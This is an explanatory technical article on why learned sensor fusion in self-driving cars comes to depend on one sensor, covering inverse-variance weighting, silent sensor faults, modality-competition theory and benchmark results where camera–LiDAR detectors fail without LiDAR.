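# Learned sensor fusion that depends on one sensor: causes, detection and containment

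## How sensor fusion works and what over-reliance means

Sensor fusion combines readings from several sensors into one estimate or decision. Self-driving cars, mobile robots and aircraft use it because each kind of sensor measures only part of the information the machine needs. A camera gives rich detail about what an object is but leaves its distance ambiguous. LiDAR measures distance precisely by timing the return of laser light, though rain and fog weaken and scatter the beam. Radar measures distance with radio waves. It works in poor visibility and measures speed directly, but it has trouble separating objects that are close together. Iqbal, Massoud and Noureldin (2026), in *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving*, point out that a vehicle has to infer most of what it acts on, such as the free space ahead or a pedestrian's intent, from measurements like these.

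Engineers combine sensors partly because the sensors complement one another and partly so that one can back up another. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) lists redundancy among the main reasons for fusion, since a second sensor that observes the same quantity can keep the system working through noise and dropouts. *A Survey on Sensor Failures in Autonomous Vehicles* (Matos, Bernardino and colleagues, 2024), which covers 108 publications, likewise lists fusion among the remedies for sensor failure. Both works assume that the remaining sensors can take over when one fails. Whether they do depends largely on how the system weights each sensor.

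### Weights from a formula

The classical method gives each sensor a weight in inverse proportion to the variance of its error. Take two sensors that measure the same distance, with independent random errors that average out to zero and have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂. The weight of the first sensor is

w₁ = (1/σ₁²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²),

and the second sensor gets the remainder. No other weighted average of the two readings has a smaller variance. The variance of the combined estimate is 1 / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²), which is always lower than that of the better sensor alone.

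Suppose sensor A has a typical error of 0.1 m and sensor B has one of 0.5 m. Then 1/σ² is 100 for A and 4 for B, so A gets a weight of 100/104, or 0.96, and B gets 0.04. The combined estimate has a standard deviation of 0.098 m. If A then develops a hidden bias that makes every reading 2 m too long, the estimate shifts by 0.96 × 2 m, or 1.92 m, but the reported uncertainty stays at about 0.1 m. The table compares this case with a few others.

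| Situation | Weight of A | Shift in the estimate | Stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sensors healthy | 0.96 | none | 0.10 m |
| A reads 2 m too long | 0.96 | 1.92 m | 0.10 m |
| B reads 2 m too long | 0.96 | 0.08 m | 0.10 m |
| A reads 2 m too long, and the system raises A's assumed error to 2 m | 0.06 | 0.12 m | 0.49 m |
| A reads 2 m too long, and the system drops A | 0 | none | 0.50 m |

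The stated uncertainty does not change with the bias because its formula uses only the sensors' assumed errors, not their readings. The same holds for the Kalman filter, the standard tool of classical fusion, which repeats this kind of weighting at every time step and combines new readings with a prediction from a motion model. The equations in Gammelli and colleagues' textbook show that the filter gives more weight to sensors with a smaller assumed variance, and that the step that updates its uncertainty contains no measurement. The 2 m gap between the two readings does reveal the fault, because it is about four times what their assumed errors would suggest, and consistency tests use such gaps.

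Variance describes only random error. Bias is systematic error, and the formula leaves it out unless someone adds it. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a sonar sensor with very precise timing. Its errors are small and symmetric in the laboratory, but some materials reflect the sound in a way that makes the measured distance too long. Giving the sensor a heavy weight is therefore justified in most places, but not in front of those materials.

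The weight of 0.96 on sensor A is the best possible as long as both sensors work as assumed. A more even split would make every ordinary estimate worse to guard against rare failures. If A is biased, the combined estimate still beats sensor B alone on average until the bias passes about 0.51 m. Beyond that point the system would do better without A, normally its best sensor, but the weight stays at 0.96. Gammelli and colleagues describe two standard corrections: raising the assumed variance of a sensor that has become unreliable, as in the fourth row of the table, or adding the bias to the unknowns that the filter estimates.

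### Weights from training

In learned fusion, the weights are set by training rather than by an engineer. A typical network has an encoder for each sensor, which turns raw data into a list of numbers called features. A later step combines the features, and a head turns the result into an output, such as a set of detected objects. Training adjusts all of these parts to reduce the error on a set of examples.

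Networks differ in the stage at which they combine information from the sensors. Early fusion combines raw data, for instance by giving LiDAR points the colours of the matching camera pixels. Intermediate fusion passes each sensor's data through a separate encoder, then combines the resulting features. Late fusion uses a complete detector for each sensor and combines their decisions. Papers use these names differently. *Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization* (Fernando, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) uses "late fusion" for networks that join features after separate encoders, which Gammelli and colleagues would class as mid-level. Many current driving systems use intermediate fusion. A common design is the bird's-eye-view (BEV) detector, a network that places camera and LiDAR features on one overhead grid and finds objects there.

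The weighting sits in a different place in each design, and often no single number represents it. In early fusion it lies spread through the first layers of the network, which mix the inputs from the start. Concatenation, the simplest form of intermediate fusion, sets the two lists of features side by side and leaves the rest to the head. Fernando and colleagues write out a small linear version of such a network, which in simplified notation is

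output = v₁ · W₁x₁ + v₂ · W₂x₂.

Here x₁ and x₂ are the sensor inputs, W₁ and W₂ are the encoders, and v₁ and v₂ are the parts of the head applied to each encoder's features. A sensor's influence depends on the product of its encoder and its part of the head. If either is close to zero, the sensor has almost no influence, however good its data are.

This network is similar to the classical formula. When each input is a single range reading, each product is a single number. Training by least squares on healthy readings from sensors A and B, over a wide range of distances, would bring these two numbers close to 0.96 and 0.04. They would stay fixed after training, so a 2 m bias in A would again shift the output by about 1.92 m. Larger networks are not linear, so a sensor's influence can vary with its readings. But if the training examples contain no faulty readings, nothing in training makes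 the network reduce that influence when a fault occurs.

A gate makes the weight explicit. A small sub-network computes a number g between 0 and 1 from the features, and the network then combines them as g × (features of A) + (1 − g) × (features of B). Because g is computed afresh for every input, a gate can in principle lower A's weight when A is biased, which the fixed formula cannot do. If the gate were applied directly to the range readings, g would have to fall from 0.96 to below 0.25 to bring the error caused by the 2 m bias under B's usual 0.5 m. Whether it falls that far depends on the data the gate was trained on. In larger networks, a gate of 0.5 does not mean equal influence if one sensor's features are much larger than the other's or if the head makes little use of one sensor's features.

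Attention computes many such weights at once. In a BEV detector that uses it, the network forms a query for each cell of the overhead grid, compares the query with the available features, and averages those features using weights that sum to one, with better matches weighted more heavily. Gammelli and colleagues say these weights depend on viewing geometry and learned compatibility. Neither is an estimate of how wrong the sensor might be, so features from a smudged lens can still match the query well and get a large weight.

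Late fusion moves the weighting out of the networks and into a rule or a Kalman filter, which combines the detectors' outputs according to the confidence attached to each. This restores the classical formula and its weakness, since the result is only as good as the stated confidences. Gammelli and colleagues warn that neural networks' confidences are often badly calibrated, and recommend adjusting them against errors measured on separate data before a filter uses them. Late fusion is attractive where over-reliance on one sensor is a concern, because each detector has to work on its own from the beginning. However, evidence that one detector has discarded is hard to recover.

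### Faults with and without a signal

*Fault Detection, Isolation, Identification and Recovery (FDIIR) Methods for Automotive Perception Sensors* (Goelles, Schlager and Muckenhuber, 2020) sorts sensor faults by cause into seven classes: a defective internal part, damage to the sensor's cover, a layer of dirt, water or ice on the cover, a mounting problem, a deliberate attack, unfavourable conditions such as bad weather, and interference from other sensors. For fusion, whether the software is alerted to a fault matters more than the cause. If the data stop or the sensor sends an error code, the software can set that sensor's weight to zero or switch to another mode. In a silent failure, the data keep arriving and look plausible but are wrong.

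Silent failures take several forms. A frozen camera keeps delivering the same frame, and each copy looks normal. A delayed sensor delivers correct but outdated data. If a system treats a 30-millisecond-old radar reading as current, the distance is off by 0.9 m at a closing speed of 30 m/s. Partial blockage removes only part of the scene. According to Goelles and colleagues, a layer on the sensor's cover can hide real objects, produce ones that do not exist, or cause the system to misclassify what it detects.

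Something as small as a shifted bracket can cause bias. Iqbal and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a camera and a LiDAR have rotated by one degree relative to each other without anyone noticing. At a range of 100 m, this displaces objects sideways by 1.75 m, enough for the system to pair a pedestrian in the image with the wrong LiDAR points. The tracking software then calculates too small an uncertainty for the pedestrian's position, and the planner, which uses that figure, accepts a gap in traffic that it should have rejected. As in the two-sensor example, an error enters at the sensor while the stated uncertainty stays small.

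Silent failures may be common. Goelles and colleagues relate only one of their seven fault classes, the defective internal part, mainly to ISO 26262, the standard for malfunctions of a vehicle's electronics. They assign the other six to a companion specification on the limits of systems that have no such malfunction. For example, a sensor with working electronics and a dirty cover may report no fault. Research has also been uneven. Of the 95 publications on automotive LiDAR they analysed, from a search that ended in 2019, 46 dealt with unfavourable conditions and two with mounting problems.

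The term "silent failure" also has a second meaning, easily confused with the one above. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) uses it for AI output that is confident and wrong while no crash or error code occurs. Both kinds of failure can occur together. In one of the paper's simulated drives, a car turned into low sun, glare saturated the camera for about 1.5 seconds, and the detector missed a pedestrian for 12 frames in a row with no internal sign of trouble. Each kind can also occur alone. A detector can miss a pedestrian in a perfect image, and a well-designed fusion system can still produce the right answer when one sensor sends it bad data.

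### Over-reliance

A system over-relies on a sensor if, when that sensor fails, it performs worse than the remaining sensors would allow. The natural measure of what they allow is the performance of a system built for those sensors alone, called the single-sensor reference. In the range example, the reference is B's error of 0.5 m, and a system with an error of 1.92 m does much worse.

The usual measure for object detectors is mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 100 that is higher when a detector finds more of the objects present and reports fewer that are not there. Suppose, with invented figures, that a detector scores 70 with camera and LiDAR together and 20 when the LiDAR fails, while a detector built for the camera alone scores 35. Of the 50-point drop, 35 points reflect what the LiDAR contributed and the camera cannot supply, so no change to the fusion method should be expected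 to recover them. The other 15 points are the loss from over-reliance. Separating the two losses requires the camera-only detector's score as well as the fused detector's scores with and without the LiDAR.

A system can fall below the reference in two ways. Its weight for the failed sensor may not drop, as in the range example, so bad data continue to affect the output. Or the network may never have learned to use the other sensor well enough, so removing the bad data leaves it with little usable information. The second can happen because the input that is quicker to learn tends to dominate training, according to Fernando and colleagues, who warn that the resulting estimator can be brittle when a sensor fails. A fault signal solves the first problem, since the software can then exclude the sensor, but not the second.

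Good performance under normal conditions is weak evidence that either problem is absent. When both range sensors work normally, adding B to A reduces the typical error from 0.100 m to 0.098 m. A network that had learned nothing from B would have a typical error about 2 per cent larger, which an ordinary test could easily miss.

A system's dependence on a sensor is also separate from whether that sensor is currently faulty. Dependence is a property of the system, and engineers can measure it while everything works. In the range example, sensor A's weight is 0.96 both before and after the bias appears, so the weight doesn't show whether sensor A is working properly. Finding the fault takes other evidence, and Goelles and colleagues divide that task into detecting that something is wrong, locating it, and judging its severity.

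Deciding what the system should do next is a separate problem. Yang and Wang distinguish three responses: bringing the machine to a safe state, such as a controlled stop; switching to a backup that keeps it running; and continuing with reduced performance, for instance at a lower speed and with a longer following distance. A backup that uses the remaining sensors helps only if it performs well enough on them, and a vehicle at motorway speed may have little time to check whether it does.

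## Theory: why training favours one input

A network can come to depend on one sensor even when all of its sensors work and carry useful information, because it learns from some inputs faster than from others. Learning from the fastest input removes much of the error early, and the error that remains may provide little signal for learning from the rest. Researchers call this unimodal bias, modality competition or modality collapse. A modality is one type of input, such as camera images or LiDAR points.

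### Two branches and two learning times

The most exact account comes from Zhang, Latham and Saxe (2024), in *Understanding Unimodal Bias in Multimodal Deep Linear Networks*. They studied networks whose output is a weighted sum of the inputs, which are simple enough to analyse with equations. If each of two sensors gives a single number, the network is

output = v_A · u_A · x_A + v_B · u_B · x_B.

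This is the concatenation network from the previous section with single numbers in place of matrices. The weight of sensor A is the product v_A · u_A. Training starts with all four numbers close to zero and uses gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts each number slightly to reduce the error.

The step for u_A is proportional to v_A, and the step for v_A is proportional to u_A, so both grow slowly while they are tiny and then rise quickly. Their growth rate also depends on the covariance between x_A and the remaining error. At the start the output is almost zero, so the remaining error is approximately the target y. The covariances of the two inputs with y are c_A and c_B, and the branch with the larger covariance finishes learning first. If that is A, its learning time t_A is proportional to 1/c_A.

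The error then stops falling for a while. The network is near a saddle point, a place where the error is almost flat although a better solution exists. Its weight for A is the best one for a system that has only A, and its weight for B is still close to zero. B's branch keeps growing, but usually more slowly when the inputs overlap, because A already accounts for part of what B could explain. Its growth rate changes from c_B to c_B − c_A · c_AB / var(A), where c_AB is the covariance between the two inputs. The ratio of the learning times is therefore

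t_B / t_A = 1 + (c_A − c_B) / |c_B − c_A · c_AB / var(A)|.

Zhang and colleagues derive this in matrix form for sensors with many readings, assuming small starting weights. Their simulations closely match the derivation.

### A worked example

Suppose y = x_A + 3x_B, where x_A has variance 4 and x_B has variance 1. If the inputs are uncorrelated, B accounts for 9 of the 13 units of variance in y. But the covariance with y is 4 for A and 3 for B, so the network learns A first. Zhang and colleagues call this a superficial modality preference, because the input that is faster to learn is the less useful one.

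| Correlation of A and B | t_B / t_A | Weight of A during the pause | Variance of y | Unexplained during the pause | Unexplained by a system built for B alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.00 | 13.0 | 9.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.5 | 2.33 | 1.75 | 19.0 | 6.75 | 3.00 |
| 0.9 | 9.07 | 2.35 | 23.8 | 1.71 | 0.76 |

At a correlation of 0.9, learning B takes nine times as long as learning A. B's growth rate is 4.8 at first and drops to 0.57 once the network has learned A. Meanwhile, A's weight overshoots its final value of 1 because it also accounts for part of B's contribution.

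If training stopped during this pause, the network would explain 93 per cent of the variance in y, which looks like success. If sensor A then stuck at its average reading, the output would be almost constant and explain almost none of the variance. A system built for B alone would explain 97 per cent. By the definition in the previous section, this is severe over-reliance.

Training to the end solves only part of the problem. The final weights are 1 for A and 3 for B, so if A sticks at its average, the network leaves 4 units of variance unexplained, compared with 0.76 for a system built for B alone. That system would give B a weight of 4.8, because B also carries information about A. Training doesn't push the fused network towards that weight, because A is always present.

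Safety engineers want sensors that overlap, but the more two sensors overlap, the less the second one adds once the network has learned the first. In the example, B's growth rate during the pause is 3(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the inputs. When ρ is 0.9, the rate is 19 per cent of what it would be for uncorrelated inputs. If the inputs are perfectly correlated, the rate is zero and the network never learns B.

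The length of the pause also depends on the scale of the inputs. Engineers often divide each input by its standard deviation before training. In this example, the network would then learn B first, and the time ratio would be 1.50, 1.33 and 1.26 at the three correlations. Correlation now shortens the pause, because both branches grow at nearly the same speed and A's has almost finished growing when B's finishes. Zhang and colleagues' general conclusion that correlation lengthens the pause therefore holds only if one input has a clear head start. Rescaling removes a head start that comes from units of measurement, but it doesn't make distance as easy to extract from a camera image as from LiDAR points.

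### How a pause becomes permanent

The later the branches meet, the longer the pause, because both inputs share the layers after the meeting point. Learning A strengthens those shared layers, which leaves B's branch less to learn. If the network mixes its inputs from the first layer, it learns both almost together. Late fusion of separately trained detectors avoids the problem, since each detector has its own error to reduce.

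Zhang and colleagues found the same trend in five-layer nonlinear networks that read a handwritten digit from two images, either of which could be noisy. They compared how long the networks took to reach 50 per cent accuracy on each image alone. In fully connected networks, the second image took 1.3 times as long as the first when the network combined the images in its first layer, and 6.4 times as long when it combined them in its last. In convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, the ratio rose only from 1.04 to 2.5.

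Early fusion can also leave a network dependent on one input. In another test, the target was the sum of one number and the exclusive or (XOR) of two others. Networks with separate branches always learned both parts, but early-fusion networks sometimes got stuck using only the first number, particularly when it varied widely. Separate branches can help when each sensor needs its own kind of processing, as cameras and LiDAR do.

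In these linear networks, the pause is temporary if there are enough data. Zhang and colleagues varied the amount of training data for a network with two inputs of 50 numbers each. With 700 examples, it learned both inputs and did better than any single-input network. With 70, the branch that learned first began to fit chance patterns in the training set during the pause, so the error on new data rose. Early stopping, the usual remedy, ends training when that error is lowest. Here the error was lowest before the network had learned the second input, so stopping then left it permanently dependent on the first. With further training, the network learned the second input but still overfitted, and it could do worse than a single-input network.

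Learning in stages also comes partly from gradient descent. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) reports that the stages persist, and take longer, when each step uses a random sample of the data, as in most practical training. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) analyses spectral gradient descent, a method related to the Muon optimiser, and finds that it learns all components of a linear task at the same speed, without the pauses. Both papers study linear networks without separate sensor branches, so it is still unknown whether such an optimiser would reduce dependence on one sensor.

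### Competition decided by the starting weights

Sometimes the data gives neither input an early advantage. For example, the two range sensors in the previous section have the same covariance with the true distance, because their independent errors add nothing to it. Their random starting weights then determine which one training favours.

*Modality Competition* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) proved that such a lead can be decisive in a nonlinear classification network. Each of two inputs passes through its own layer of neurons, and the network adds the results. The neurons respond weakly to small signals, and their response rises more than proportionally as the signal grows. A neuron that already matches a useful feature slightly better than the others therefore improves much faster.

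If two branches start with strengths of 0.011 and 0.010, and each grows at a rate proportional to the square of its strength, the second will have reached only 0.10 when the first reaches 1. The first branch, which started 10 per cent stronger, is then about ten times as strong. In the linear network, growth is proportional to strength, so two branches with equal rate constants would keep the 10 per cent gap.

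Huang and colleagues assume that each input is occasionally too weak to identify the class. A network trained on one input fails on roughly those examples only. A jointly trained network learns to use one input for each class, while the other input's features stay close to their random starting point. Its error is then about p₁μ₁ + p₂μ₂, where μ is the share of examples on which an input is too weak and p is the chance that the network learns to use that input. If, for illustration, μ₁ is 1 per cent, μ₂ is 5 per cent, p₁ is 0.8 and p₂ is 0.2, the joint network would fail on 1.8 per cent of examples, compared with 1 per cent for a network trained on the first input alone. A system that used both inputs well would fail only when both were weak, which would be about 0.05 per cent of examples if those weaknesses were independent.

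An input with a stronger signal is more likely to win, but even a much weaker input can still win. *Shaping Initial State Prevents Modality Competition in Multi-modal Fusion* (2025) uses a measure that multiplies the strength of an input's signal in the data by how well its starting weights match the relevant feature. If an input is clearly behind on this measure when joint training starts, it loses.

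The proof holds for a very large number of classes, K, and a network with a fixed final layer. Under these conditions, the losing branch has an error of at least 1/K when used alone. This bound is far above the error of a network trained on that input alone, but also far below the error of random guessing. The theorem therefore shows that joint training can damage a branch, but not that the branch is useless as a fallback.

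### Greedy learning in trained networks

Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*, looked for the imbalance in networks that classify images and video. Under their greedy-learner hypothesis, a network comes to rely on the input it learns from fastest and does not go on to learn from the others. Their networks have one branch per input. The branches exchange information through links, and each makes its own prediction.

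To measure dependence, they defined the conditional utilization rate, the share of a branch's accuracy that is lost when it can no longer see the other modality. For a network with colour and depth video, the rate for depth is

u(depth | colour) = (accuracy of the colour branch with depth − its accuracy without depth) / its accuracy with depth.

Wu and colleagues removed the depth information by replacing the depth features that reach the colour branch with their average over the training set. In a network that recognised 25 hand gestures, the colour branch lost 63 per cent of its accuracy without depth, while the depth branch lost 1 per cent without colour. Without depth, the colour branch could therefore have been right at most 37 per cent of the time.

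Wu and colleagues also trained networks on two identical copies of one input, because depth might be the better input for this task. They repeated the training with many learning rates and random starting weights, including 60 runs on the gesture data. With identical copies, the difference between the two rates averaged about zero and was spread evenly on both sides. With different inputs, the average shifted from zero by about 0.4 for gestures and 0.1 for front and rear views of 3D objects. So an individual network can favour one copy by chance, as Huang and colleagues' theory would suggest, while differences between real inputs make networks tend to favour the same input.

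Ordinary accuracy did not always reveal the problem. On gestures, the joint network scored 79.8 per cent and the best single-input network 77.6 per cent, so fusion appeared to work. The problem became obvious in a test with digits, where colour predicted the digit well in the training data but poorly in the test data. A network given only grey images scored 99 per cent, while the joint network, given the same grey images plus coloured ones, scored 45 per cent.

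A low conditional utilization rate may mean that the network neglected the input, or that the input adds nothing the other doesn't already supply. Two fully redundant sensors could both have rates near zero in a well-trained network. Distinguishing neglect from redundancy requires the single-sensor reference, which for gestures would be a network trained on colour alone. Wu and colleagues also found that learning speeds and utilization rates followed similar patterns, which supports their hypothesis but doesn't prove that speed is the cause. Stronger evidence comes from changing the speeds during training, as some rebalancing methods do.

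### Critical periods and modality collapse

In Zhang and colleagues' linear networks, the second input catches up if training lasts long enough, but ordinary deep networks may not recover. Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2022), in *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks*, found that a temporary fault in one input early in training can cause lasting dependence on the other. They split each picture into left and right halves and sent the halves through separate branches, so neither input was inherently better. They blurred the right half for the first part of training, then trained on sharp images for another 180 epochs, or passes through the data. If the blur had lasted long enough, the units near the output still responded almost only to the left half.

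Classification accuracy fell less than this would suggest, since the left half alone was often enough. The effect was larger in deeper networks. In another experiment, the network had to recognise actions from two video frames, and the motion between them mattered. When the researchers paired frames from unrelated videos early in training, final accuracy fell by up to 20 per cent.

Long, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Overcoming Cross-modal Fusion Bias in Multimodal Anomaly Detection*, reported a similar effect in systems that find defects in industrial products from colour and depth images. They scored the systems out of 100 by how reliably they ranked defective products above sound ones. One system scored 95.4 normally, 88.2 after early training with blurred colour images, and 78.4 after early training with both inputs blurred. Another 200 epochs on sharp images raised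 the 78.4 only to 79.3. Blurring both inputs later in training, followed by more training on sharp images, left the score at 94.1. Blurring both inputs shows that early training matters but gives little evidence of competition between them. Better evidence of competition is that one input dominated early joint training even though the systems learned from each at a similar pace when trained on it alone.

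These results lead to conflicting advice. Kleinman and colleagues recommend training on all inputs together from the start, because separately trained branches may never learn information that only the combined inputs provide. *SiMO* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains each branch separately first, to keep the faster-learning branch from suppressing the other. The two groups have different aims. Separate training suits a system that must keep working after losing a sensor, while joint training suits a task that needs both inputs at once, such as judging motion from two frames.

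Modality collapse is the extreme case, in which a network relies on some of its inputs and ignores the rest. Chaudhuri, Dutta and colleagues (2025) attribute it to inputs sharing neurons in the layers that combine them, in *A Closer Look at Multimodal Representation Collapse*. Training tends to use only a few independent directions in those layers, so a single neuron may carry useful features from one input and noise from another. Reducing that neuron's weight suppresses the useful features along with the noise. Training then settles on a compromise in which the noisier input contributes little, even if it also holds useful information.

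They also derive a lower bound on the share of neurons that mix inputs, and say this bound rises with the square of the number of inputs. If all encoders are the same size, however, the bound is 1/2 for two inputs, 2/3 for three and 3/4 for four, which is a much slower rise. Their experiments used hospital records and digits presented as images and sound. Other researchers propose different causes. *Mitigating Strong-Modality Collapse in Multimodal Learning via Inverted Asymmetric Fusion* (2026) includes uneven overfitting and conflicting gradients in its list. Several of these causes could operate in the same network.

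### From small networks to vehicles

Wen and colleagues provide the evidence closest to driving. In their work on systems in which several vehicles share what their sensors detect, a detector trained jointly on LiDAR and camera data did worse than one trained on LiDAR alone. Their hypothesis, which agrees with the theory, is that LiDAR points give 3D positions almost directly, whereas a network has to infer them from images, so the LiDAR branch learns faster and holds back the camera branch.

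The theory cannot predict how large the effect will be in a particular vehicle. Its formula for the learning times assumes small random starting weights, while many practical networks start from encoders already trained on other data. The formula also assumes a fixed set of examples, but a controller's mistakes, unlike a classifier's, change the vehicle's position and therefore what its sensors measure next. A planner that relies heavily on one input, such as the vehicle's own speed, may score well on recorded drives and still behave badly when it controls the vehicle. Accuracy measured one example at a time cannot show whether such errors grow or die out.

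A single weight per sensor is also too coarse for real detectors. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Jaber and colleagues, 2026) recorded which sensor detected each of about 400,000 objects in three driving datasets. The camera alone detected 16.8 per cent of traffic cones, nearly six times the share for trucks. Camera-only detections were most common at 10 to 30 m, a range that designers usually leave to LiDAR, and detecting objects behind the vehicle depended more on LiDAR than detecting those in front. Some of these differences reflect what each sensor can detect rather than what training neglected. But an average over all objects could hide a strong dependence on LiDAR for trucks behind the vehicle.

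## Experiments that remove or corrupt one sensor in object detectors

To measure how much losing a sensor affects a detector, researchers take one already trained on camera images and LiDAR points, delete or degrade the data from one sensor, and score the detector again without retraining it. Most standard detectors keep more than half of their score without cameras but lose all of it without LiDAR.

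### How the tests work

Much of this work uses the nuScenes-R benchmark, which Yu and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection*. They argued that popular driving datasets come from expensive vehicles built to record clean data, so good scores on them are a poor guide to performance on ordinary cars. They wrote software that adds faults to clean datasets and applied it to nuScenes, a set of drives recorded with six cameras and a 32-beam LiDAR, and to a similar dataset from Waymo. The original labels remain correct because a broken sensor doesn't move the objects around the car.

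The software simulates seven faults, which Yu and colleagues chose from problems they had met on real vehicles. The LiDAR may cover only part of its surroundings, or get no points back from an object, as happened with a black car in the rain. Camera images may be missing, or dirt may cover the lens. To imitate dirt, the researchers sprayed mud on a transparent film, photographed it against a white background and pasted the spots onto the dataset's images. The camera may also shift on its mounting, and either sensor may get stuck on an old frame. Later papers also simulate a LiDAR with only a few working beams.

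Yu and colleagues argued that a fusion detector that loses one sensor should at least match the single-sensor baseline. They tested three fusion detectors, PointAugmenting, MVX-Net and TransFusion. Without LiDAR points, all three scored zero on both datasets, even though every camera image was intact.

### Results for standard detectors

Newer detectors behave much the same way. The table gives mAP scores from *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025). DETR3D uses only cameras, and CenterPoint uses only LiDAR. The two BEVFusion detectors are separate designs with the same name.

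| Detector | Clean | LiDAR lost | Cameras lost | LiDAR sees only 120° ahead | 4 of 32 beams | Object points missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D (camera only) | 34.9 | – | 0.0 | – | – | – |
| CenterPoint (LiDAR only) | 56.2 | 0.0 | – | 15.7 | 20.9 | 28.4 |
| TransFusion | 66.9 | 0.0 | 61.6 | 20.3 | – | 34.6 |
| BEVFusion-AD | 67.9 | 0.0 | 56.2 | 21.1 | 43.0 | 39.2 |
| BEVFusion-MIT | 68.5 | 0.2 | 58.8 | 22.0 | 46.4 | 63.2 |
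| DeepInteraction | 69.9 | 0.0 | 53.9 | 21.2 | 46.5 | 60.8 |
| UniTR | 70.5 | 0.1 | 60.4 | 22.4 | 47.7 | 38.3 |
| SparseFusion | 71.0 | 0.0 | 59.7 | 24.0 | 49.8 | 65.2 |

The partial failures help to explain the zeros. When the LiDAR covers only the 120 degrees ahead, a third of the circle, the cameras still cover all of it. Yet each fusion detector scores about a third of its clean result, as if it found almost nothing outside the LiDAR's view. A detector that did as well as BEVFusion-MIT inside that view and as well as DETR3D outside it would score roughly 46 instead of 22. This is only an estimate, because mAP for the whole circle is not a simple weighted average of the mAP in each part, and objects are not spread evenly around a car.

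With four beams, the LiDAR still covers all 360 degrees, but sparsely. CenterPoint scores 20.9 on these points alone, and DETR3D scores 34.9 on the images alone. The fusion detectors with reported results score well above both, between 43.0 and 49.8. They evidently use the images well when they have some LiDAR points to combine them with, so their collapse without LiDAR doesn't mean that they make no use of the cameras.

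The last column is less reliable. When Yu and colleagues gave each object a 50 per cent chance of losing all its points, their detectors' scores fell by roughly half, which suggests the detectors missed many objects that were plainly visible in the images. But BEVFusion-MIT scores 63.2 in the table, while another group reports 34.3 for it in nominally the same test. The scores may differ because the test's description also fits a milder version, which removes half the points from every object and leaves most objects detectable.

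### Comparing the losses with single-sensor detectors

*Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) also provides the scores needed to calculate over-reliance. The researchers retrained the standard detectors in a common setting and reported scores for a camera-only and a LiDAR-only detector for comparison. The calculation for BEVFusion-MIT is as follows.

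| | LiDAR lost | Cameras lost |
|---|---|---|
| Score with both sensors | 66.9 | 66.9 |
| Score after the loss | 0.0 | 56.2 |
| Single-sensor reference | 32.6 (camera only) | 56.3 (LiDAR only) |
| Drop explained by the missing information | 34.3 | 10.6 |
| Loss from over-reliance | 32.6 | 0.1 |

About half of the drop from removing LiDAR is therefore unavoidable, and the other half comes from over-reliance on LiDAR. Almost all of the drop from removing cameras comes from losing information that LiDAR cannot supply.

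The figure of 0.1 is probably too low because CenterPoint is not the best LiDAR-only detector. On the rainy scenes in nuScenes, Park and colleagues list CenterPoint at 59.2 and a LiDAR-only version of TransFusion at 64.0. A test with simulated darkness also suggests that 0.1 is too low. Zhang, Wang and Zuo left the LiDAR data unchanged and darkened the images until DETR3D scored only 2.0, but BEVFusion-MIT still scored 62.1. If those images held almost no usable information, LiDAR alone can support a score of about 62, and the score of 56.2 without cameras includes a loss of about 6 points from over-reliance on them. But BEVFusion-MIT may extract more from dark images than DETR3D does, which would make the loss smaller.

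The choice of camera-only reference matters just as much, since three camera-only detectors score between 30.1 and 44.0 on the same rainy scenes. A fair reference would use the same image encoder and training data as the fusion detector, but few published comparisons do this. The choice hardly affects the conclusion about losing LiDAR, because a fusion detector that scores zero is far below all three.

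Over-reliance on cameras can also be severe. In Yu and colleagues' tests, MVX-Net scored 61.0 with all sensors working, but 17.5 with intact LiDAR and only the front camera. CenterPoint, which uses no cameras, scored 56.8. Losing only the rear camera left MVX-Net with five cameras and a score of 45.8, still below CenterPoint's. The two detectors process LiDAR differently, but that is unlikely to account for the 39-point gap between CenterPoint and MVX-Net with only the front camera.

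TransFusion, by contrast, still scored 64.4 with only its front camera, down from 66.9. Yu and colleagues suspect that it tolerates camera faults because the cameras contribute little to it. Adding them had improved the detector by only 1.5 points on a related score. Such a detector is safe against camera failure but gives little protection against LiDAR failure, so a small drop after losing one sensor does not necessarily mean that a detector is robust.

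### What a score of zero means

A detector could score zero without LiDAR data for several reasons. LiDAR may have crowded out the cameras during training, as the theory of modality competition would suggest. The empty LiDAR input may be unlike anything in the training data, or the detector's design may need LiDAR to make any use of an image.

A detector trained only with working sensors has never processed a scene without LiDAR points. When the points are missing, its LiDAR encoder produces unfamiliar values, and the layers that combine the sensors may respond badly even if the camera features are good. Zhang, Wang and Zuo tested this with their own detector, Grace-BEV. Its image path works without LiDAR, and they first trained that path on camera images alone. Without LiDAR, the detector scored 5.2 if the later joint training had never included missing LiDAR, and 32.8 if a quarter of the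 training samples had lacked it. Both versions had a usable image path, but the first could barely use it. The share of training samples without cameras also fell from a half to a quarter between the two versions, so the missing-LiDAR samples may not explain the whole difference.

A detector's design can produce the same result. To place image features on an overhead grid, a detector needs distances, and some designs take them from LiDAR. Grace-BEV has both a LiDAR-guided path and one independent of LiDAR. Without LiDAR, the trained network scored 0.0 when restricted to the LiDAR-guided path and 31.6 when restricted to the independent path. Its parameters were identical in the two tests, and its training had included missing LiDAR.

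PointAugmenting and MVX-Net attach image features to LiDAR points, so they can't use the images when there are no points. TransFusion uses LiDAR to propose possible objects and then adds information about them from the images. For at least the two point-based designs, the architecture guaranteed the zero score in the 2022 results, regardless of training.

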